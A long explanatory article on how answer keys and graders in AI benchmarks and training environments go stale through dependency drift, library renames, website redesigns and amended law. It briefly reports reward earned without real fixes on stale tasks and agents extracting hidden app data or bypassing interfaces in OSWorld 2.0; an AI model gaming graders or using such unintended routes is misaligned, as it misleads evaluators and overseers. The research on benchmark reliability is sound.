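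One program begins by importing two operations from `qiskit.extensions`. That module no longer exists as of v1.0.0, because the operations now belong to `qiskit.circuit.library`, so the program stops at the import before reaching its bug. In another case, Qiskit changed a printed label from `q_0` to `q`, and a test that compared text rejected a correct result.

Pinning made few of the bugs reproducible because no choice of surrounding packages can restore a name that Qiskit itself has dropped. In the study's "pinned" setup, the researchers installed the new Qiskit, fixed compatible versions of the packages around it, and removed those that conflicted with it. This raised the number of reproducible bugs from zero on every version from 1.0.0 onwards to at most 8 of the 37 on versions 1.x and 6 on versions 2.x. Adjusting package versions alone would have fixed only 4.6% of the failures.

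Pinning in the usual sense, using the original version of Qiskit, would work much better. But Bugs4Q does not record which versions its creators used, so Ohto and colleagues had to infer the starting version from the release date. That may be one reason nine bugs failed even the loosest standard at the start.

Bugs4Q-Robust is a version of the dataset with its programs edited to work on Qiskit v2.3.1. The edits updated old imports and, in 12 of the 37 entries, replaced `execute`, a function that Qiskit had removed, with the two calls that now do the same job. If any failure counts, 78.4% of the bugs are reproducible, but only 59.5% fail for the original cause. The difference is seven bugs, nearly a quarter of the 29 that appear to be restored. Their tests fail before the fix and pass after it, as they should, but the error before the fix doesn't match the original report.

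Some bugs can't be reproduced with a new interface. One program was wrong because its author left out a mathematical step that the old interface required. The new interface performs that step automatically, so the mistake no longer has any effect. If a developer kept such a task in a training set, a model could earn the reward without changing the program.

### The same faults in training environments for coding agents

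Training environments for coding agents rely on the same kind of tests, and developers can save storage by rebuilding these environments. Separate Docker images for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified take up 605 GB. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 89 GB by storing only a Python environment and a copy of the project for each task. Creating those environments required reinstalling the packages, and some tasks then failed even with the reference solution.

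The clearest case is `astropy-8872`, a task from the astronomy library astropy. Its tests load the plotting library matplotlib, which calls a function named `enablePackrat` in a third package, pyparsing. The installed version of pyparsing has renamed this function `enable_packrat`, and the old name still works but triggers a warning. The test run treated that warning as an error and stopped before running any tests, even though neither astropy's code nor its tests mention the function.

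In `xarray-4687`, a test expected two values to have the same class, but one was a `pint.Quantity` and the other a `pint.registry.Quantity`. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a different version of pint, a package for physical units. In `sphinx-10435`, the typesetting system LaTeX exited with errors, and other tests found output that differed from the stored text. `requests-2317`, a task from the requests library, failed because its tests contact outside servers and the machine had restricted network access. The setup caused this last failure rather than age, but the same tests would also fail if those servers closed.

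Nine tasks had many failures that were hard to diagnose, so Yuan and colleagues ignored the failures and counted the tasks as passed. For other tasks, they removed individual tests. These workarounds replaced false negatives with false positives. When they scored the same submissions with the official images and with their own system, their system accepted seven more solutions from a smaller model and eleven more from a larger one, and it rejected none that the official system accepted. The workarounds therefore raised the models' scores by about 1.4 and 2.2 percentage points, respectively.

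They were stricter with training data, keeping only the roughly 20,000 of SWE-smith's approximately 50,000 tasks that worked with the default installation commands. This avoids wrong rewards but changes the mix of tasks, because projects with unusual or outdated requirements are more likely to be dropped. The researchers note that the dropped tasks are solvable but need more setup work.

Selection on that scale is common when developers build environments from old code. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSWE*, name decaying dependencies, unavailable packages, outdated interfaces and missing system libraries as the main obstacles. They had an AI agent start from a bare Ubuntu system and install whatever a project needed until the existing tests ran. They then repeated the relevant tests five times, with and without the reference solution. For three of the benchmark's four task types,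 these steps cut the number of candidates from about 3,000 to 800, 800 to 200 and 7,000 to 1,000. The study does not report how many candidates were lost because of age rather than flaky or unsuitable tests. Tasks that pass such a screen can still drift later, as some have in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

One part of BeyondSWE deliberately uses this kind of breakage to test agents. In 178 tasks, the environment contains a new version of a dependency, and the agent has to update project code written for the old one. Ohto and colleagues did the same kind of work by hand for Bugs4Q. The best system tested, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, completed 49% of these tasks.

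A frozen environment can also penalise knowledge of newer software. In another BeyondSWE task, the project used an old version of Django, a framework for building websites. The agent rewrote a method in a style it associated with a newer version, and the tests failed. The verdict was right for the installed version, but if most of a model's training tasks use old versions, the rewards will favour interfaces that current projects have abandoned.

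### Proof checkers

A proof checker can reject an old proof even though its theorem is still true. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, has a small core program called the kernel, which tests each completed proof against fixed logical rules. Unless the kernel has a bug, a proof it accepts stays valid. But people and models do not write proofs in the detailed form the kernel reads. They write short commands, called tactics, and refer to known results by name, and Lean expands these into a complete proof. Many of the names come from Mathlib, a shared mathematical library of about 1.9 million lines. If its maintainers rename a result, Lean cannot expand an old proof that uses the previous name, so the kernel receives no proof to check.

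The usual error is therefore a false negative, in which the mathematical argument is still correct but its text no longer compiles. A false positive can occur if a change alters what a theorem says. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this can happen by accident. If someone moves code and forgets to close a section, assumptions from that section can carry over into later theorems and change their meaning.

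Renaming is very common in Mathlib, so its maintainers have a deprecation system. When they rename a result, they keep the old name for several months with a marker that points to the new one. During this time, old proofs still compile, with a warning that gives the replacement. Lean looks up imported files before it can issue such warnings, so when the maintainers rename a file, they keep a file under the old name that still works and shows what to import instead.

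This system suits projects that update every few months. A benchmark that stays on one version for two years and then jumps to the latest will miss the whole warning period for many names, so its old proofs will fail with no hint about the replacement. The warnings are also unlikely to affect a model in training, because a proof that compiles with a warning normally earns the same reward as one without, until the old name disappears and the reward drops to zero. Treating warnings as errors would give an earlier signal, but it would also reject proofs that still work, as happened with astropy.

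Proofs can break even if every name they use still exists. Baanen and colleagues distinguish flexible tactics, which apply to many situations, from rigid ones, which need the current goal to have an exact form. The flexible tactic `simp` simplifies a statement using all the suitable rules in the library. If Mathlib gains a new rule, `simp` may simplify further than before, and a rigid tactic on the next line may no longer find the expression it was supposed to rewrite. Mathlib has an automatic check that warns authors about this combination.

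Because of such changes, projects that use Mathlib generally pin the exact version of Lean that Mathlib requires. *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) points out that models complicate this solution. The recent models it examined all had training cutoffs before the latest Mathlib releases, and models often use names that no longer exist. A verifier with a newer Mathlib will reject those attempts even when the reasoning is sound.

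Lu and colleagues also measured how long finished proofs keep compiling. Their system uses a language model to shorten proofs and checks each change with Lean. They took 194 model-written proofs from miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, that compiled under Lean v4.19.0. They then tried to compile the original and shortened versions, unchanged, under later releases.

| Lean version | Original proofs that compile | Shortened proofs that compile |
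|---|---|---|
| v4.20.1 | 194 | 194 |
| v4.22.0 | 187 | 189 |
| v4.26.0 | 141 | 168 |
| v4.29.0 | 140 | 166 |

Ten releases after v4.19.0, 28% of the original proofs no longer compiled, although every theorem was still true. Most failures appeared between v4.22.0 and v4.26.0, so here too they came in a burst rather than at a steady rate.

The shortened proofs lasted longer, perhaps because they contain fewer steps that a library change could affect. But on PutnamBench, a set of harder competition problems, the long originals survived better than the shortened versions. Shorter proofs can rely more heavily on powerful automatic tactics, whose behaviour is liable to change, so length alone is a poor predictor of how long a proof will keep compiling.

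## What happens to graders that depend on live websites, and do frozen copies help?

Many tasks for web agents (models that operate a browser) run on live websites. Developers can store an old software package, but they can't stop someone else's website from changing. The graders rely on detailed assumptions about how those sites present information, so when a site's owner redesigns a page, the grader can fail an agent that did exactly what the task asked.

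OSWorld, which the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024, is the best-documented example of a benchmark with graders that depend on live websites. It has 361 tasks in general use, and each gives the agent a Linux virtual machine with programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. The agent controls the mouse and keyboard through short Python commands. When it finishes, a program written for that task checks the machine's final state, not the steps the agent took. In a browser task, part of that state is a page on a website run by someone else.

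### How a redesign makes a grader reject a correct action

A web page is a set of nested elements written in HTML. Developers give many elements a class name, mainly to control their appearance, and a grader can use that name to find the element it needs to read. It can also use an XPath, which gives the element's position in the nesting. An absolute XPath starts from the top of the page, so `/html/body/div[2]/span` points to the `span` inside the second `div` of the page's body. A grader can also read the page's address, because many sites put search terms and dates in it.

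In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, Daniel Kang describes an OSWorld task whose grader looked for an element with the class `search-date`, which the website had since removed. The agent took the right actions, but the grader couldn't find the element and marked them wrong.

Absolute XPaths are even more fragile. Epoch AI's review of OSWorld describes a task that asks for the cheapest New York hotel on TripAdvisor for two adults next weekend. The grader checks for elements at exact XPaths, so a change to the site's structure would make the task unsolvable. For example, if TripAdvisor added a banner above the results, the second block could become the third, and the XPath would point to the wrong place even though the hotels hadn't changed. The grader also has to work out the dates of "next weekend" each time it runs.

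*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten agent benchmarks. In the Chrome section of OSWorld, one of the ten, changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks. The paper reports that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points in that section.

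That figure is probably an upper limit. Thirteen tasks are 28% of the 46 Chrome tasks, so the loss could be that large only if UI-TARS had completed all 13 correctly and the grader had rejected every one. This is unlikely for an agent that scored 40% on the repaired benchmark. Kang's post also does not mention that the 28% covers only the Chrome section. Across all 361 tasks, 13 broken graders can lower a score by at most 3.6 points.

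### Fifteen months of repairs to OSWorld

According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), OSWorld's developers spent more than 400 person-hours on four rounds of checks before release and hundreds more on maintenance afterwards. Even so, within 15 months they had collected about 300 reported issues, many from AI companies that used the benchmark. About ten people spent roughly two months repairing the benchmark, and the lab released the result as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

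Three groups of repairs dealt with changes on live websites:

| Problem | Example | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Page structure or content | Apple changed the address format of its product comparison page | New code for reading pages; checks on the address instead of the HTML; approximate address matching; a flag for volatile tasks |
| Blocked access | Budget.com introduced CAPTCHAs, tests meant to keep programs out | Proxy servers; fixed network addresses; replacement sites, such as Ticketek for SeatGeek |
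| Expired or unavailable bookings | A campground named in a task no longer had places | Booking windows of eight months or more instead of four; new locations; better calculation of relative dates |

Some of these repairs will need repeating. A grader that checks the address doesn't depend on page layout, but sites change their addresses too, as Apple did. Approximate matching tolerates small changes but may accept a wrong page. No change to a grader can restore a feature the site has removed, such as speedtest.net's option to export results as a CSV file, which one task involved.

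Many of the 300 issues had been there since release, so they were not cases of expiry. One task asked for a purple background without specifying a shade. Another asked the agent to join two CSV files but didn't say what to do with the second header row. The developers had also marked a change to the VS Code editor as impossible, although an agent could make it by installing an extension.

XLANG Lab's post doesn't break the issues down by cause, but Epoch AI's review suggests that website changes caused a minority of them. The review found that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, or roughly 36, rely on live data from the internet. Those tasks can't account for most of the 300 reports unless each had several problems.

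Epoch AI also judged that about 10% of tasks had serious errors even after the repairs. One stored answer was 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27, and a car rental grader required a noon pickup although the instruction gave only the days. Errors like these can remain for years even when the page never changes.

XLANG Lab reports that the update mainly changed the graders and edited instructions only when necessary, but Epoch AI reports that it altered most instructions and that a further 10% changed later. Either way, some of the rise in OSWorld scores may come from repairs to the benchmark.

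### How other web benchmarks handle expired tasks

Estimates from other benchmarks are similar. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12% of sampled tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, expired within a year. *WebFovea* (2026) tested an agent on 100 live-site tasks and found 13 in which the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 20 years instead of 100. Differences in definition are not expiry, so the share of expired answers is somewhat below 13%. The researchers could not reach another 16 sites from their network.

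When nobody maintains a benchmark, each user repairs it differently. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, and its creators have not actively maintained it. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), the developers of the agent Browser Use dropped 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. The developers of Skyvern, another agent, changed a search for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. Both teams reported WebVoyager scores, but for different sets of tasks.

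*RMSWeb* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for web agents, moved the dates in booking tasks forward and ran all its models in the same period, so any change to a site should affect every model about equally. This makes comparisons between those models fairer, but it doesn't make their scores comparable with results from a year earlier.

A failed task may mean that a site has a new layout or that the task has become impossible. *PersonaTrail* (2026) uses two steps to tell these apart. A program first replays recorded clicks on the live site, which costs little because it requires no language model. If at least three replays reach the recorded final page, the task stays. Otherwise, a capable model receives the exact target and tries to reach it by any route. If it succeeds, the task is still possible. The developers try to repair tasks that fail both steps and exclude those they can't.

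Graders can also avoid relying on page elements. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) checks only the information in the agent's final answer, so the agent can use any site, whatever its layout. *EverydayBench* (2026) compares each claim in a response with the current version of the page the agent cites. This keeps the grader up to date, but the response can become outdated before it is graded. For example, an agent may correctly report a hotel price on Monday, but the judge may find a different price on Friday.

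To measure this effect, *EverydayBench* regraded the same saved responses to 77 tasks after 20 and 30 days. Comparisons between agents stayed largely stable, but individual claims could lose their support. In training, such a delay would make the grader mark some correct attempts wrong, so developers who use live pages should grade each attempt soon after it finishes.

### Why pinned containers still broke in Terminal-Bench

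Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, each in a Docker image that its developers built in advance and pinned. People and language models reviewed the tasks before release. But, as in BugSwarm, the tasks could still download files from outside the image while running.

According to Terminal-Bench's May 2026 release note, an audit found problems in 28 tasks, including nine whose outside dependencies had changed since the benchmark was built. The developers fixed all 28 and released Terminal-Bench 2.1. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the full account, covers the same 28 tasks but classes 12 as drift. It also lists 16 tasks whose instructions and tests did not match and eight with environment problems, mostly too little time, memory or processing power. These counts overlap because some tasks had two kinds of defect.

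Nineteen agents attempted both versions. Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 points, while the two weakest agents lost a little. The ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order), and no agent moved more than three places.

The 12 points are not a measure of drift, however. Averaging the pass rates that Buchanan and colleagues report for each task gives a different picture:

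| Defect | Tasks | Average pass rate before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift only | 8 | 44.8% | 40.2% |
| Drift and a mismatch between instructions and tests | 4 | 37.5% | 54.6% |
| No drift | 16 | 28.9% | 50.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from tasks with faults unrelated to drift. The five largest gains, which make up 63% of all the change in pass rates, were in tasks that had not drifted but whose tests had rejected valid solutions. Where drift was the only defect, the repairs slightly lowered the average pass rate, though most of the individual changes are small enough to be due to chance.

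One likely reason is that drift often broke the reference solution but not the agents' attempts. In six of the eight tasks affected only by drift, the repairs included a change to the reference solution. A stored script that downloads a file from an old address fails, while an agent can look for the new address.

Drift also produced false positives in at least one task, `overfull-hbox`. A broken build left the tests without the correct output to compare against, so they accepted responses that the repaired tests reject. The pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the fix.

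The cheaper language models that Buchanan and colleagues tried as auditors were poor at identifying drift. They agreed only weakly on which tasks had drifted, with a kappa of 0.21 to 0.41 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The maintainers therefore rely on rerunning the reference solution. Rerunning it catches any change that breaks that solution, but would miss one that affects only other valid approaches.

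The repairs removed outside dependencies where possible and pinned the rest. This matches the usual advice. Zhu, Jin and colleagues, for example, recommend that developers freeze the whole environment when they release a benchmark and avoid websites that keep changing.

### Working copies of real websites

A saved page is a poor substitute for a website because an agent needs to click, type and submit forms. With Mind2Web's saved pages, for instance, researchers can only test whether a model predicts the next recorded action. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, therefore uses working copies. Its developers host 31 websites themselves, with MailHub standing in for Gmail, TeamChat for Slack and TravelHub for Booking.com. The names differ from the originals partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't continue on the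 real Gmail by mistake.

Each copy keeps its data in a structured file. Before a task begins, a setup program loads the starting data, such as a set of emails or an unfinished expense claim. The agent then uses the site through a browser. Afterwards, the grader compares the final data and any uploaded files with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average.

This removes the problem behind `search-date` in two ways. The site no longer changes, and the grader reads the stored booking or message rather than the page that displays it. If the developers redesigned a copy, the verdict would stay the same as long as the data format didn't change. A grader for a live site can rarely do this, because outsiders can't access the site's database.

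Some parts of OSWorld 2.0 can still change. Agents may search the open web during a task, and a language model assigns 11.5% of the total score. In the published runs, that model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also answered agents' questions in the role of the user. If the provider withdraws that model, later runs will need a different judge.

Freezing also preserves any fault in the grader. WebArena, an older benchmark, hosts its own copies of websites, yet its LLM judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the duration of a journey when the correct answer was 63 minutes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues estimate that grading faults raised WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

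The main drawback of a frozen copy is that it becomes less like the live site over time. MailHub's grader can give the same verdict on the same email in 2026 and 2029, but Gmail will have changed by then, so success on MailHub will be weaker evidence of success on Gmail. An agent trained only on the copy would also learn an outdated interface, as happens with old software libraries.

*OSWorld 2.0* warns that an agent might also learn the peculiarities of a frozen copy. In its tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 extracted hidden application data in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about a third. Those figures include desktop programs, but they show that agents already use routes that a real website might not offer.

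Freezing more than one version of a website is a partial answer. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests agents on past versions of websites, so researchers can see whether an agent copes with a redesign without having to wait years for one. They still can't see how the agent would handle a design that doesn't exist yet.

### Training in an invented world

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) built *SearchGym* to train models that answer questions by searching, after finding many time-sensitive labels in the data used for Search-R1. Unlike those in a frozen copy of real websites, SearchGym's people, cities and companies are all fictional, so no outside event can make an answer wrong.

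The construction has four steps:

1. A program creates a network of about 3,600 entities and the relations between them, such as a person's employer or a city's country.
2. A language model writes a page in the style of Wikipedia for each entity, using the facts in the network.
3. For each relation, the researchers run 15 search queries and keep the relation only if at least five of them find the right page.
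4. A language model turns paths through the network into questions. One question might lead from a person to a city, then to its country and the country's language, and the longest paths have 12 links.

This produced about 41,000 questions for $50. The model in training can search for pages or open one, and its reward depends on how many words its final answer shares with the reference answer. Because the facts are invented, the model can't answer from memory. Training raised the share of simpler test questions that Qwen3-8B answered from 17.6% to 75.0%, and the share of complex ones from 3.3% to 40.6%.

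Those results were measured in the invented world. To test whether the skill transfers, Zhang and colleagues gave the trained models questions about the real world. The models used live web search to answer difficult research questions from GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to answer seven simpler question sets. The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B with ASearcher, an earlier training method that its developers had used both on the live web and offline.

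| Training | GAIA, live web | xbench-DeepSearch, live web | Average of seven sets, 2018 Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchGym | 42.7% | 49.0% | 58.6% |
| ASearcher, live web | 38.8% | 32.0% | 54.6% |
| ASearcher, offline | 26.2% | 43.0% | 56.6% |

(For the two live-web tests, a question counts as solved if any of four attempts is correct.)

The model trained on fictional facts therefore did at least as well on the live web as one trained there, and its training needed no paid searches, which cost more than $500 per run in live training. Its 3.9-point lead on GAIA is weak evidence of an advantage because it amounts to only four of the 103 questions. Its 17-point lead on xbench-DeepSearch is much harder to attribute to chance.

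Transfer was less consistent across models and types of question. When Zhang and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the average on the seven sets was only 46.5%. After training, Qwen3-8B scored 67.6% on HotpotQA, whose questions need several pieces of evidence, compared with 45.9% for the untrained model with a single search. On Natural Questions, which mostly needs one lookup, it scored 53.3%, slightly below the untrained model's 54.5%. SearchGym seems to have taught models to chain searches together more than to find a single real fact.

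In addition to the fictional training, Zhang and colleagues trained the models for 200 steps on questions from existing benchmarks, using the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, to help them adapt to real documents. They tested the effect of removing other parts of the method but not this one, so it is unclear how much of the transfer depends on those 200 steps. The steps may also have brought back some expired labels. The seven simpler sets test transfer to real text from 2018, not to the present.

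SearchGym also has only one page per entity, written from one set of facts, so training on it gives models no practice at choosing between an old page and a newer one that contradicts it. Real searches often return both, which is the situation that misled models in the *HoH* experiment.

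## What happens to legal answer keys when the law is amended?

Courts can keep applying a statute for years after its repeal, whereas a redesigned web page replaces the old version. This is because courts generally apply the law that was in force when the relevant events took place, a principle called non-retroactivity. The right answer to a legal question therefore depends on the date of those events. Governments also publish the date each new rule takes effect, and few other changes that affect answer keys have such a precise public date.

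For example, Article 219 of the French tax code sets the standard rate of corporate tax. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) gives the rate as 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. A stored answer of 33⅓% is therefore wrong for a company's 2026 accounts but will always be right for its 2018 accounts. The official database gives start and end dates for every version of an article, including versions that take effect as late as 2031, so a developer can sometimes know in advance when a label will expire.

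This makes updating a legal answer key riskier than updating a factual one. Replacing "China" with "India" corrects the population question, but replacing every 33⅓% with 25% would make the answers to all the questions about 2018 wrong. A developer can therefore introduce errors by putting a new answer on a question about the past, as well as by leaving an old answer on a question about the present.

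The date that determines which version of the law applies may appear only as a detail in the story. In an invented case from *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a German police officer stops an apparently drunk driver on 3 March 2017 and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful at the time. An amendment that took effect on 24 August 2017 lets the police order such samples themselves, so the same act would have been lawful less than six months later.

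### The ways in which law changes

Amendment is only one kind of change. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, built test questions from seven relations between legal acts in EUR-Lex, the official database of EU law. These include repeal, implicit repeal, extension and correction, which affect an answer key differently:

| Change | Example | Effect on an older answer key |
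|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Germany raised the limit on an auditor's liability for negligence from €1 million to €1.5 million for companies outside the capital markets | The old amount is wrong for later audits |
| Repeal | Thailand repealed its 1992 Civil Service Act | The key cites a law that no longer applies to new events |
| Implicit repeal | A new act sets a different tax bracket without mentioning the old act | The key is out of date, but no repeal notice reveals it |
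| Extension | A new act prolongs a temporary measure | An answer that the measure has lapsed becomes wrong |
| Correction | An official notice corrects a mistaken threshold | The answer may have been wrong from the start, so it never expired |

A repeal can also be partial. One of the questions concerns European fishing quotas on 30 December 1983, when a new regulation had replaced the rules for saithe but an older one still governed herring. A program that marked all the earlier rules as repealed would introduce an error for herring.

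Bui and Tran Minh (2026), in *Vietnamese Legal Ontology*, linked questions and answers from Vietnam's largest legal portal to dated versions of the laws they cite. Of the 78,361 answers whose citations they could trace, 36% cite a law no longer in force. Most of these answers were correct when written, although one they examined relied on a labour code that Vietnam had replaced years before it was written. The share that is wrong today is probably lower than 36%, because a new law often keeps much of the old one.

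The text under an article number can also change. Bui and Tran Minh found 2,525 citations whose article number leads to different text in the current law. An answer's publication date did not always identify the right version either, since the wording of the answer matched a different version for 2,520 citations.

### How much of the law behind Thai court decisions has changed?

The largest audit of this kind is in *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark of Thai law published in November. The audit compared the law cited in 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts, the oldest from 1935, with the text in force on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited provision had changed.

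| Court | Decisions | Cites amended law | Cites repealed law | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 51,566 | 56.1% | 11.0% | 67.1% |
| Constitutional Court | 2,025 | 2.7% | 59.8% | 62.4% |
| Administrative Courts | 101,315 | 26.2% | 16.4% | 42.6% |
| Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases | 1,744 | 19.3% | 3.9% | 23.3% |

(A decision that cites both amended and repealed law counts as repealed.)

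The Constitutional Court's figure is high because Thailand replaced its constitution in 2007 and 2017. The specialised appeal court has the lowest figure, but its decisions only go back to 2016.

These percentages overstate how many answers would now be different. A decision is counted if just one section has changed, and any change of wording qualifies, even if the rule stays the same.

The team's earlier benchmark, NitiBench, looks very different at first. Its main part has 3,729 questions on the Civil and Commercial Code, written from the 2024 text, and only 2.3% of its citations were out of date two years later. One outdated citation concerns the minimum age for marriage, which changed with Thailand's marriage equality act.

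The two figures are compatible because a low rate of change per section can affect half of all decisions in a few decades. Suppose that every cited section had a 2.3% chance of changing in each two-year period, independently of the others. After 20 years, about 21% of single citations would be out of date, but a decision that cited three sections would have a 50% chance of containing at least one outdated citation.

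Real changes are less regular than this, because a legislature can replace a whole act at once. In 69 of the 74 narcotics cases in NitiBench+, for example, the court applied law that Thailand has since repealed.

One way to avoid the problem is to use only recent cases. NitiBench did this for its tax questions, which come from rulings issued after 2021 that match the latest tax code. None of the questions was out of date two years later, but the restriction left only 50.

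Akarajaradwong and colleagues also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. In 44 of them, at least some reference answers cite statutes, but only ten benchmarks give a full date for every item and only nine identify the version of the statute. Their conclusion that none grades a model on the version it uses is too strong, because their list includes two 2026 studies that score the choice of version, Prior and colleagues' German study and a Chinese one. Of the 39 benchmarks released before 2026, only four fully identify the version, so nobody could automatically check most of the rest for expired answers.

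### One case, two texts

NitiBench+ has 1,670 items drawn from the decisions of three courts. Each item gives the facts of a case, its date and one or more questions. The reference answers are passages copied from the court's decision. Three LLM judges compare each response with the reference answer and grade it from 0 to 10 under the Thai Bar Council's rules for marking essays. The median of their grades is the final score, and a response with the wrong verdict can score no more than 4.

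In one item, an insured woman died without a spouse, children, living parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claims her old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. Section 77 quater of the Social Security Act lists the relatives who can receive this money. When the Supreme Court decided the case in 2014, the list did not include siblings, so the sister lost. A 2015 amendment added a rule that puts full siblings first when there are no listed heirs.

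Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the same model each version of the section. With the text from the time of the decision, it answered that the sister could not claim the money, as the court had held. With the current text, it answered that she was first in line. Both answers follow from the text supplied, but only the first is right for this case.

If a developer removed the date to make a general question about social security, a verifier using the label "no" would reject the answer that is correct today.

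The researchers then repeated this comparison on the whole benchmark with 13 open-weight models. Each model received the sections the court had relied on, once as they stood on the decision date and once as they stand now. The reference answers were the same both times.

| What happened to the cited law | Items | Average points lost with the current text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
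| Amended | 759 | 0.25 |
| – the rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| – only the wording changed | 331 | 0.00 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

Repeal probably hurts performance the most because the current law contains no text for the repealed section, whereas an amended section still gives the model a related rule.

These losses are modest on a ten-point scale, but they were larger for better models. Muse Glimmer 30B, the strongest of the 13, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law, probably because a capable model relies more effectively on the text it receives, even when that text is wrong. The experiment did not include the leading proprietary models.

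It also varied what the models read without changing the answer key. The results show that the version of the law matters to an answer, but not how many correct responses an outdated key would reject.

A grader that checked only the final verdict would miss most of the loss. With the right version of the law, the share of responses that agreed with the court rose from 57.6% to 59.2% on amended law and from 53.9% to 58.4% on repealed law. Most of the gain in scores came from better reasoning behind correct verdicts, so the social security case, where the verdict itself flips, is not typical.

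### Why text comparisons and citation scores fall short

A program can easily detect that a section's text has changed, but not whether the change affects an answer. One amendment to Thailand's divorce law replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" and kept the equal division of property. But an amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced a reference to "the two preceding sections" with a reference to section 115 alone, which removed a buyer's protection under section 114 and changed the answer to the question.

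Across the benchmark, larger edits tended to lower scores more, but small changes to a rule still lowered them by 0.21 points on average, and even large changes to wording barely lowered them. Some edits may have been misclassified as rule or wording changes, and the study describes the classification in one place as manual and in another as done by the LLM judge.

Many legal benchmarks check which sections a response cites. NitiBench+ gives a citation score from 0 to 1 that combines two measures: the share of the response's citations that the court also used, and the share of the court's citations that the response found. The score compares section numbers, and section 77 quater kept its number when the law was amended in 2015. A response that cites this section therefore gets the same credit whether it concludes that the sister can claim or that she cannot.

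The measured evidence for this blind spot is weaker than the argument for it. On items where the rule changed, the current text lowered the citation score by 0.04 and the main score by 0.45. Akarajaradwong and colleagues treat the citation drop as negligible, but the main score's scale is ten times as long, so each drop is about 4% of its scale.

Citation scores also reflect repeals, since a model can't easily cite a section that is missing from its prompt. Across all items, Google's Gemma 4 31B had a citation score of 0.65 with the current text and 0.78 with the earlier text. The method mainly misses changes to the content of sections that kept their number.

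NitiBench+ selects the version of each law in force on the day of the court's decision, although its appendix notes that courts apply the law in force when the facts occurred. If the law was amended between those dates, the text labeled correct could be a version that the court did not apply. The study does not report how often this happened.

### Do models favour old law or new law?

Models make both kinds of mistake, and which one they make seems to depend on when the law changed. Prior and colleagues studied amendments to German law, using questions that a language model drafted from successive versions of six statutes. Legal experts accepted 312 of the 697 questions. Of these, 115 concern amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024, later than the training data of the two models tested on them, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

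In one question, a tenant sends an email on 20 February 2025 objecting to the termination of a lease. Objections needed a handwritten signature until 1 January 2025, when email became sufficient. The tenant's objection is therefore valid, but a model that has learned only the earlier rule will classify it as invalid.

Another language model graded the responses against the experts' reference answers. The table shows how often each model's conclusion earned full marks on the 115 questions:

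| Information available | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 40.0% | 24.3% |
| Web search | 47.0% | 63.5% |
| Statutes filtered by date, found by text similarity | 83.5% | 87.0% |
| Statutes filtered by date, chosen from a table of contents | 83.5% | 83.5% |

Even the 40% overstates how well the models did, because many questions have only two possible conclusions. Without outside information, neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any question. Claude declined to answer 22 questions, but in most other cases the models confidently applied the superseded rule.

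In the other 197 questions, an earlier version of the law governs the facts, as in the blood sample case. Three newer models (ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) reached the right conclusion on 26% to 50% of these questions from their own knowledge. The date filter raised this range to 39% to 81%. Prior and colleagues looked for a bias towards recent law by comparing facts from before and after October 2014. The difference was significant only with web search, where models did better on the more recent facts, so the evidence of a general bias is mixed.

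A larger study of Chinese law, *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found a much clearer bias. China's Civil Code took effect in 2021 and replaced separate laws on contracts, property, marriage and other subjects. The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. In half of them the court applied the Code, and in the other half it applied the earlier laws because of when the events occurred.

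The models saw the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the applicable provisions in the right version. The score is the number of correct provision-version pairs divided by the number of provisions that either the model or the court selected. If a court applied two provisions of the old Contract Law and a model named one correctly but gave the Civil Code version of the other, the score would be 1/2.

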